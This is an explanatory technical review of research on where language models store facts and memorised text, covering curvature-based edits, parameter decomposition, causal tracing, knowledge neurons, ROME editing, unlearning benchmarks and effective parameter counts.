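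| Edit | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

Both methods that delete directions generalised to the quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which deletes single weights. BalancedSubnet had trained on particular passages to forget, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of directions. Curvature has a negligible advantage over plain SVD in this model and a clearer one in a one-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6% survived SVD. The K-FAC edit also raised perplexity by a fifth, so the directions it removed had helped the model predict ordinary text.

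The effect on other abilities was uneven. These are the scores after the K-FAC edit as a share of the original.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the bottom row is partly a result of tuning. The order of the other rows is more informative. Guessing may raise some of the reasoning scores, but MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, allows a comparison between subjects in the same format. After editing, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score went from 26.1% to 26.3%. On one school-level problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead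 of 260.

Jin and colleagues attributed a similar early loss of closed-book recall to a shortage of weights rather than to where facts are stored. Merullo and colleagues provide one piece of evidence against that explanation here. Before deleting anything, they measured how strongly each task's activations interact with low-curvature components. Arithmetic and closed-book questions interacted with these components more than open-book questions did, which matches the order of the later damage.

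Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. Merullo and colleagues ranked the kinds of fact by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier model trained on different data.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether low-curvature directions hold memorised answers or precise mechanisms for calculation. They also warn that further training may bring memorised text back.

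### Why memorised items can be sharp singly and flat on average

Earlier studies had linked memorisation to high curvature. If a model has memorised an example exactly, a small change to the relevant weights sharply increases the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues, however, removed memorised text by deleting directions of low curvature. These findings can both hold because the earlier studies measured curvature for single examples, while Merullo and colleagues measured it averaged over many.

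Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 items. Each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and none along the others' directions. Each also has a curvature of 5 along one direction that all 1,000 share.

| Direction | Curvature for the item that uses it | Average over 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One item's own | 100 | 0.1 |
| Shared | 5 | 5 |

The private direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one for its own item, but only one-fiftieth as sharp on average. Averaging dilutes the private directions. This description is more accurate than Merullo and colleagues' statement that they "largely cancel", because Fisher curvature is never negative.

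They confirmed the pattern in an image classifier, where they could control what the model memorised. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. After they deleted low-curvature directions from the first and last MLPs, the model reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the deleted directions had, on balance, been lowering it.

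Measuring the importance of directions instead of weights therefore avoids the arbitrary choice of axes, but the result still depends on the choice of data. A direction that only one fact depends on ranks low when importance is averaged over general text, just as the weight on a rarely active input ranks low in the three-input neuron of the first section.

### Looking for the right units first

Eigenvectors are limited as units because they must be perpendicular to one another, and a network's working parts may not be. Parameter decomposition instead tries to learn the parts before ranking them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible on any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network,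 so the method needed too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by making each component the product of two vectors, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model this way. They write each matrix as

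W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

where U_c and V_c are vectors, and there may be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every token. A subcomponent with importance 0 should be removable, fully or partly, without changing the output. One with importance 1 must stay.

The strictest requirement is that it must be possible to remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination without damage, not just all together. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations optimised to do as much damage as possible. The requirement handles both kinds of interaction that make single deletions misleading. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both is harmless but removing one is not, so both count as important. If either of two parts is enough, removing both does damage, so the method can't classify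 both as unimportant.

Removing a subcomponent also has the same effect in any equivalent parameterisation of the network, because rotating or rescaling the weights changes the subcomponent along with them. Causal importance therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as single-weight scores do, or on the scale of the weights, as curvature does.

The decomposed model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, of which 28 million are outside the token embeddings. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token. Going by the sizes of the matrices, 205 subcomponents contain 0.3–0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the 28 million. The count ranged from 19 per token in the second layer to 92 in the last.

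These 205 subcomponents do not fully reproduce the model. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents and 2.94 with only those of non-zero importance, which means a perplexity about 26% higher than the original's. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training. The remaining 98% of subcomponents therefore still affect the output on a given token, though their individual effects may be small.

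They also cannot be removed in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most harmful combination and measured the resulting change in the output probabilities by KL divergence, where zero means no change. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but these results mean that "unimportant" holds only for combinations that have not been too carefully chosen to do harm.

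The number of subcomponents in use may be a property of the network rather than of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues reran the decomposition, allowing between half and four times as many subcomponents as before. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the original one. With transcoders, which approximate each MLP by a larger set of sparsely active features, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number allowed.

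Subcomponents in the decomposition can also span several attention heads, the units removed in many ablation studies. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token and would normally be called a "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, so ablating only the "previous token head" would have missed part of the mechanism.

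Both of these subcomponents are important on nearly every token, and the method is weakest in such cases. In a reply on a forum post about the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers said the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all of them were used on every token. Larger models may have many such circuits.

Subcomponents may also need to be grouped into larger mechanisms, and curvature does not seem to be the best guide for that. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* reports an informal experiment in which grouping subcomponents that are important on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms of a small network better than grouping them by Fisher information. Mayner had predicted the opposite. Grouping by shared use also did better than grouping by K-FAC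 in the 67-million-parameter model.

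## Locating where a model stores facts, and testing the location

To find where a model stores a particular fact, researchers test the model on that fact alone. They might give it the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which it should complete with "Seattle", and look for the layers, neurons or weights that produce the answer.

### Three claims about one location

The claim that a layer stores this fact may mean one of three things. The layer's output may carry information about the answer while the model processes the prompt, in which case the layer is active for the fact. The layer may be necessary, so that the model cannot answer without it. Or the fact may be changeable there, so that new weights in that layer make the model answer "Paris" without changing its answers about other facts.

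A layer can be active without being necessary for the answer, and editing a layer can change the answer even if the layer is neither. Suppose the model answers with the highest-scoring city. Layers A and B each add 3 to Seattle's score, and layer C adds nothing to any city's. A and B are active, but neither is necessary, because Seattle still leads by 3 if one of them is removed. Layer C is neither active nor necessary, yet an engineer can change the answer to Paris by making C add 7 to Paris's score whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle.

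### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which damages the input and then repairs one activation at a time:

1. Run the prompt normally. Record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as they enter the network. The model now has little information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
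3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token put back the activation from the normal run. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as a fraction:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one activation raised the noisy run's probability to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 43%.

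Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts to test where GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls information. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

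To check whether the MLPs retrieved the information or only passed on what other parts had already retrieved, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention outputs fixed instead made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the subject's properties as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

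This is good evidence that the middle MLPs are active when the model recalls facts. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because restoring an activation shows only that the activation can bring back part of the answer after damage. Nepal and colleagues' deletions suggest that most facts don't depend on any single layer.

The average also hides differences between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and for many of them the layer with the largest effect was outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that the best-known editing methods change. The location is also approximate, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. With a window of five, the "effect of layer 6" is the effect of restoring layers 4 to 8.

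### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single MLP neurons in BERT, which fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by integrated gradients:

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is z, and P′ is its gradient. If only this neuron changes, the score equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability when the neuron is switched off. The gradient at the normal activation could be close to zero even for a neuron that matters, as with the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues, so Dai and colleagues average the gradients at 20 points between zero and the normal activation.

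In practice the score may only approximate the effect of switching off one neuron. BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, and Dai and colleagues report that scoring them for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds. That is too short to vary the neurons one by one, so the program presumably varied many together. The scores would then add up to the effect of switching off the whole group, but individual scores might not be exact.

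For the Space Needle, the search goes as follows:

1. Write several differently worded sentences that express the fact, with a blank in place of "Seattle".
2. For each sentence, score every MLP neuron at the position of the blank.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons that most of the sentences have in common. The required share starts at 70%, and the researchers adjust it until the facts in a relation have an average of two to five neurons each.

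Because of the last step, the reported average of 4.13 neurons per fact mostly reflects the settings and does not show how compactly BERT stores facts.

The suppression test is more informative. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. As a control, Dai and colleagues chose a similar number of neurons based only on the size of their activations. Suppressing those lowered the probability by 1.5%. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients were also more specific to individual facts. Two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons, compared with 1.92 for the control.

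These neurons therefore contribute to particular facts, but a fall of 29% does not show that they are necessary. A fall of that size would lower the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 57%, still higher than that of any other city. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed the model's answer as intended between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

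Niu and colleagues also ran the same search on grammar, which involves nothing like a stored fact. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. The search found one BERT neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that such neurons respond to which words tend to occur together.

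In these grammar tests, suppressing the neurons reversed the model's preference between the two forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Grammar and facts were about equally localised on a measure of concentration that needs no adjustable threshold. So finding a few influential neurons does not by itself show that they hold a piece of knowledge.

Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found their main effect in the middle layers. The two teams studied different models and measured different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer. The middle-layer effect in GPT-2 XL occurs earlier in the text, at the end of the subject's name.

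*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether some neurons are *relation-specific*, meaning that they serve a relation, such as "is the capital of", whatever the country. The researchers switched off candidate neurons for one relation and compared the effect on the model's recall of that relation's facts with the effect on its recall of facts about other relations. The more neurons they switched off, the more of that relation's facts the model failed to recall. Some neurons served several relations, not all of them closely related, and some served the same relation in another language. Switching off one relation's neurons could also improve answers about other relations.

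The gradual damage suggests that a relation depends on a sizeable group of neurons, and that different facts fail at different points as the group shrinks. The improvements elsewhere show that a neuron can help the model recall one fact and hinder its recall of another. The neuron's average importance over many facts may therefore be close to zero even though it strongly affects individual facts.

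### Key-value memories and the ROME edit

Both searches draw on a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues that an MLP works like a memory with keys and values. Its output is

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. The weights into the neuron act as a key, because they determine which inputs activate it. The weights out of it are the value that it adds to the residual stream. According to Niu and colleagues, Geva and colleagues found keys that respond to simple patterns in the text, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a".

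Meng and colleagues use the whole vector of activations as the key. When the model reaches the end of "Space Needle", the neurons of one MLP have a pattern of activations k*, and the down matrix W turns it into the output Wk*. Rewriting the fact then means finding a matrix Ŵ that maps k* to a new output v* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The solution, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), is

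Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C holds the average products of the matrix's inputs, estimated from Wikipedia text. Apart from a constant factor, it is the matrix that SparseGPT uses as its Hessian. To make the model answer "Paris", an engineer takes these steps:

1. Place the Space Needle's name after 50 short random texts, record the activations that enter the down matrix at the end of the name, and average them to get k*.
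2. Use gradient descent to find the output v* that makes "Paris" most probable, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Add the correction to W.

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output changes by the same vector, v* − Wk*, multiplied by

r = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The output for a subject whose key has r = 0 does not change, and the output for one with r = 0.1 changes by a tenth as much as the edited subject's. The correction is a single direction in weight space but generally alters nearly all of the matrix's weights, about 10 million in GPT-2 XL. A successful ROME edit is therefore not evidence that a few individual weights store a fact.

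Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 10,000 statements. GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer to 22.2% of them before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so installing an answer successfully is weak evidence for the memory model. Meng and colleagues also report a more relevant result, that ROME's changes carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects alone, while earlier methods achieved only one of the two.

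The same group's later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once. Hase and colleagues note that when editing a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers.

### The gap between tracing and editing

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers where that fact has its largest tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this by using ROME on 652 facts in GPT-J, at nine different layers. They measured success by

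rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

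A ceiling effect may account for part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left tracing little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues' wider comparison is less open to this objection. It covered four editing methods and five tasks:

- replace the fact with a false one;
- make the model give the answer it gave in the noisy run;
- erase the fact;
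- strengthen it;
- make the model give the right answer even when the subject is noisy.

In these tests, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. Although this left much more to explain, the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even for the last task, which most resembles tracing. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, another set of facts, a localisation method that zeroes activations, and facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

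Hase and colleagues argue that tracing addresses a different question, namely where information about a fact passes through the model, and they do not infer that it is invalid. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 can bring back the answer regardless of which earlier weights produced it.

They also suggest that an edit can override a fact without rewriting it. The edited layer may add enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh the evidence for "Seattle" from other layers, as layer C did in the example. ROME's success across nearly all the tested layers fits this explanation. It would still be surprising if one layer could replace another so easily, and neither team settled whether it can. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, while Meng and colleagues cite evidence that exchanging them changes little.

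There is good evidence that middle MLPs are active when the model processes the name "Space Needle", and that an engineer can change the model's answer by editing any of many layers. Neither result identifies weights that are necessary for producing the fact.

### How much of a fact an edit changes

An edit may change the answer to one form of a question but not to another, so even "changeable" needs a qualification. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when the sentence began with "Ottawa", its output still identified Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, the answer for whom to see about a toothache became a lawyer, but the answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

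In Niu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, ROME changed the edited statement itself 96–100% of the time. Its scores were much lower when they reversed the statement or used a synonym. They also cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues that tested the consequences of edits. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from one in Dublin to Harvard, the model should say the person studied in Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of such consequences.

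Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of wording, which they do not consider knowledge. The reversal test only partly supports this. ROME attaches the new answer to the key for "Canada", and a sentence that starts with "Ottawa" produces a different key. If the original model learned the two directions separately, editing one would leave the other unchanged even if the edit changed exactly the right weights. The synonym failures are harder to explain this way, because any useful memory should give the same answer for "toothache" and "tooth pain".

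### Planting information in known weights

Nobody knows where a model stores a fact it learned naturally, so researchers can only compare one localisation method with another, which is circular. They can avoid this by choosing the weights first, training new information into them, and then testing whether the methods find it.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes an early benchmark of this kind by Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), who chose some neurons in each layer and trained only those on particular passages. They also found that attribution methods picked largely the same neurons for different memorised passages. Such methods may find neurons that help with recitation in general, but not the ones that distinguish one passage from another.

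In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with 1,200 invented personal profiles. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a group's profiles could change only those weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and keep the other three.

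Making a trained model forget chosen information without retraining it from scratch is called unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues compared four methods:

- SimNPO trains all the weights against the answers to be forgotten.
- AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits MLPs in early and middle layers.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update.
- The "oracle" may update only the weights that really received the profiles to be forgotten.

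They scored each weight by how the method changed it, and measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO reached 0.515 and the two localisation-based methods did no better, while the oracle reached 0.915. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the best for each method, so a poor choice of score cannot explain the low values.

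This is a weak test of whether localisation could work on ordinary facts. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random, so every large matrix contains roughly the same share of them, about 15%, and no module is a much better choice than another. Training that doesn't confine a fact to randomly chosen weights might concentrate it in particular modules, which AlphaEdit or MemFlex could in principle select. The researchers also checked precision within the modules that these methods edited and found no improvement.

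Despite its near-random precision in targeting the planted weights, SimNPO made models forget almost as well as the oracle did and better than either localisation-based method, though it slightly reduced their general ability. The oracle's advantage was clearer in a test of whether the information could come back. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other personal data and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked in 200 attempts. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant to leaking phone and driver's licence numbers.

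The oracle's advantage may not come from knowing the location, because it also used a different training objective from SimNPO and updated far fewer weights. The main comparison does not include a version of the oracle that updates a random set of weights of the same size, which would separate the benefit of choosing the right weights from the benefit of changing only a few. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier findings that success in unlearning is not causally related to targeting the weights that localisation methods select.

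Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices added to a large one. Their localisation score correctly identified where the facts were stored in 17 of 18 pairs. They then tried to remove 36 facts by updating each place in turn. Updating the place where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 facts, or 47%.

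That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because updating the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the pairing suggests, the place where a fact was stored would therefore match the best place to update it about 50% of the time. The experiment does show that where a fact was stored made almost no difference to where an update worked best. It doesn't show whether location matters when neither place has such a general advantage.

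### Unlearning in located and random weights

Localisation is useful for unlearning only if updating the located weights works better than updating a random set of the same size. Qian and colleagues included this control in tests on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with a dataset derived from questions about fictitious authors. Each localisation method selected about six million weights from the MLP down matrices, taking all the weights leading out of a neuron together. NPO and SimNPO are closely related training objectives for unlearning. The score is the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other behaviour. The table shows each method's score minus the score for random selection, so a negative number means that the method did worse than random selection.

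| Basis for choosing weights (method) | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information (FILA) | +0.001 | +0.008 |
| Gradients (GRAIL) | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| Activation patching (AP-MLP) | −0.025 | −0.091 |
| Storage score (Storage) | −0.028 | −0.155 |
| Activations (Activation-Down) | −0.035 | −0.142 |
| Activations (Activation) | −0.036 | −0.148 |
| Gradients (MemFlex) | −0.090 | −0.203 |
| Causal effect (Projected Causal) | −0.106 | −0.125 |
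| Weight attribution (WAGLE) | −0.132 | −0.291 |

Seven of the nine methods did worse than random selection under both objectives, and the other two did better by less than 0.01. Qian and colleagues' own method, which ranks neurons by the predicted effect of the planned update minus a penalty for expected damage elsewhere, beat random selection by 0.005 and 0.007. They call these margins descriptive because parts of their results came from different evaluation runs. The small positive differences therefore mean little, but the large negative ones are harder to dismiss. Weights closely tied to the target may also support information that the model should keep, which would make them a poor place to intervene.

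The best weights to update also depend on the training objective. For the same model and information, the sets of weights that Qian and colleagues' score selected under NPO and SimNPO overlapped by only about a quarter. On LACUNA's data, the ranking of methods changed with the kind of information. All eight competing methods beat Qian and colleagues' method at removing birth cities, but most did worse than it on the other three fields.

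*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) provides more favourable evidence for localisation. It compares two ways of locating facts. One selects components by their effect on the output, using methods such as causal tracing. The other examines what the components do and selects the MLPs that look up facts about a subject. The researchers matched the number of parameters across methods and used random components, randomly chosen MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as controls. Updating the lookup MLPs removed facts more robustly than updating the components found by output tracing or training the whole model, and it made the facts harder to relearn.

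If that result holds more widely, localisation can help with unlearning, but a large effect on the output is the wrong criterion for choosing a component. A component can have a large effect because it retrieves the fact or because it passes on what another component retrieved. Updating a component that passes the fact on may hide the fact but leave the retrieval intact. However, unlearning does not always require locating each item. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues suppressed memorised passages without finding where the model stored any of them.

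Another difficulty is that unlearning changes the network in which the fact was located. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the components that matter before further training may not be the ones that matter afterwards. It finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter later.

Qian and colleagues tested a way to revise the choice during unlearning. In their main LACUNA comparison of this method, revision improved six of twelve runs and left the other six unchanged. No run could get worse, because the method compares the final scores of several options, including the original choice, and keeps the best. The median gain was only 0.0025, but the mean was 0.165, so a few runs account for most of the benefit.

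### Specialised parameters

Localisation may work better on some models than on others. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the MLPs of twenty openly available models. In more advanced models with stronger factual knowledge, each group of MLP parameters tended to concentrate more on similar kinds of knowledge.

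Published models also differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them cannot by itself show that specialisation improves a model. Hong and colleagues therefore added training experiments and concluded that specialisation helps a model use its stored knowledge efficiently. Identifying parameters that specialise in a kind of knowledge is still much less precise than locating one fact. Parameters that specialise in geography, for example, could be used for facts about the Space Needle and thousands of other places.

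Unlearning seems to do less collateral damage when a model represents the information to be forgotten separately from the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) changes only the model and keeps the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. For the same amount of forgetting, models with more separate representations lost less of what they should keep under all three algorithms tested.

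Given these findings, negative results from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J may understate what localisation can do in newer models, although random selection also outperformed most localisation methods in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which are several years newer. The weights for a particular fact can be hard to find even when a model stores its facts fairly separately.

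## Counting parameters and comparing models

A parameter count treats a super weight the same as a weight that pruning can delete without loss. The usual distance between two models, which adds up the squared differences between corresponding weights, also treats all weights alike. Whether a weighted version of either measure would be better depends on what it is meant to predict. The raw count determines how much memory a model needs, but the training data may have determined the values of far fewer parameters. Two models can also be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function.

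### MacKay's effective number of parameters

In 1992, David MacKay used a count in which each direction in weight space contributes only as far as the training data determine it. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, write it as

N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the training loss, and α is the strength of a prior that pulls the weights towards zero. The prior alone gives every direction a variance of 1/α. If the loss has curvature λ in a direction, the data reduce this variance to 1/(λ + α). The data therefore remove a share λ/(λ + α) of the prior variance, and this share is the direction's contribution to the count. The table shows a model with three parameters and α = 1.

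| Eigenvalue | Variance before data | Variance after data | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The three parameters count as 1.5. This count depends on the amount of data, because the curvature of the total loss grows with the number of examples. Ten times as much similar data would raise the eigenvalues to 1,000, 10 and 0.1, and the count to 2.0.

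Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with k parameters and n examples, where n is smaller than k, at least k − n directions keep all their initial variance. In a linear model with 1,000 weights, 200 examples can therefore determine at most 200 parameters. This limit matters less for language models, which often train on many more tokens than they have weights.

The effective number of parameters can fall while the raw count rises. Maddox and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different widths. As width increased, error on new images fell, rose and fell again. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, the effective number fell along with the error. Maddox and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing models that have the same parameterisation and fit their training data about equally well.

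The second condition is necessary because rescaling a network's weights changes the curvatures without changing the function. For example, making one weight ten times smaller could raise an eigenvalue from 0.01 to 1 and its contribution from 0.01 to 0.5.

The choice of α can matter even more. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured the curvature of each attention head and MLP in Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on a task of closing nested brackets. They found no gap between a few large eigenvalues and a remainder near zero, which would have made the count the same over a wide range of α. Over part of the range they tested, the count grew roughly as the 0.6th power of 1/α, so reducing α a hundredfold would multiply the count by about 16. A count of effective parameters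 therefore means little without the value of α used to obtain it.

An effective count also differs from a sum of importance scores because each direction contributes at most 1, however steeply the loss curves along it. Eigenvalues of 100 and 10,000 therefore count almost the same. Ji and colleagues saw the effect of this in Pythia-1B's training. For most components, changes in their counts tracked changes in the damage from deleting them fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.47. For the 26 components they had identified as doing the bracket task, the correlation was only 0.09. These components had become more influential along directions that the data already determined.

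### The local learning coefficient

MacKay's formula treats the loss as a parabola in every direction. In a neural network, the loss can be completely flat in some directions and rise more slowly than a parabola in others. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for such models, measures the volume of good solutions instead of the curvature. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, their volume follows

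V(ε) ∝ ε^κ

The exponent κ is the local learning coefficient. If the data determine all d parameters and the loss is quadratic, κ is d/2, so 2κ can serve as an effective number of parameters. A direction in parameter space that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to this number.

| Loss near the minimum | Directions with non-zero curvature | κ | 2κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 2 |
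| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, every second derivative is zero at the minimum, so MacKay's formula would count no parameters. The loss still constrains the weights, and the learning coefficient counts this constraint as half a parameter. For a larger example, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that can settle into several solutions. One solution fixes three more parameters than another, and its learning coefficient is higher by exactly 3/2.

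Lau and colleagues also prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. Rotating the residual stream or rescaling one matrix against another therefore leaves it unchanged, which is a clear advantage over MacKay's number.

For a real network, nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly, so researchers estimate it by random sampling:

1. Start from the trained weights w* and move them at random. The sampling favours weights with a low loss, and a pull of strength γ keeps them near w*.
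2. Average the loss L over the sampled weights.
3. Compute κ̂ = nβ · [average L(w) − L(w*)], where n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/log n.

If the loss is quadratic, each direction that the data determine well adds ½ to the estimate, whatever its curvature, because samples stay closer to the minimum where the loss is steeper. Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on networks without non-linear functions, for which theory gives the true coefficient, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values for other networks are unknown, and Lau and colleagues advise comparing only the relative estimates of models that differ in one respect, such as the learning rate.

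The estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the coefficient of one trained model many times, varying only the sampler, and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. Ji and colleagues found that, at standard settings, the sampler moved each of Pythia-1B's weights by several times the typical size of a weight. The sampled models then make different predictions from the trained model, so they don't describe the region around it.

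When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the model's predictions, the estimate almost equalled half of MacKay's number. Terms beyond curvature typically changed the estimate by 0.03%. The learning coefficient is the better definition, but at this scale, its estimates near the trained weights have so far provided almost no information beyond a curvature count. They also depend on γ much as MacKay's number depends on α.

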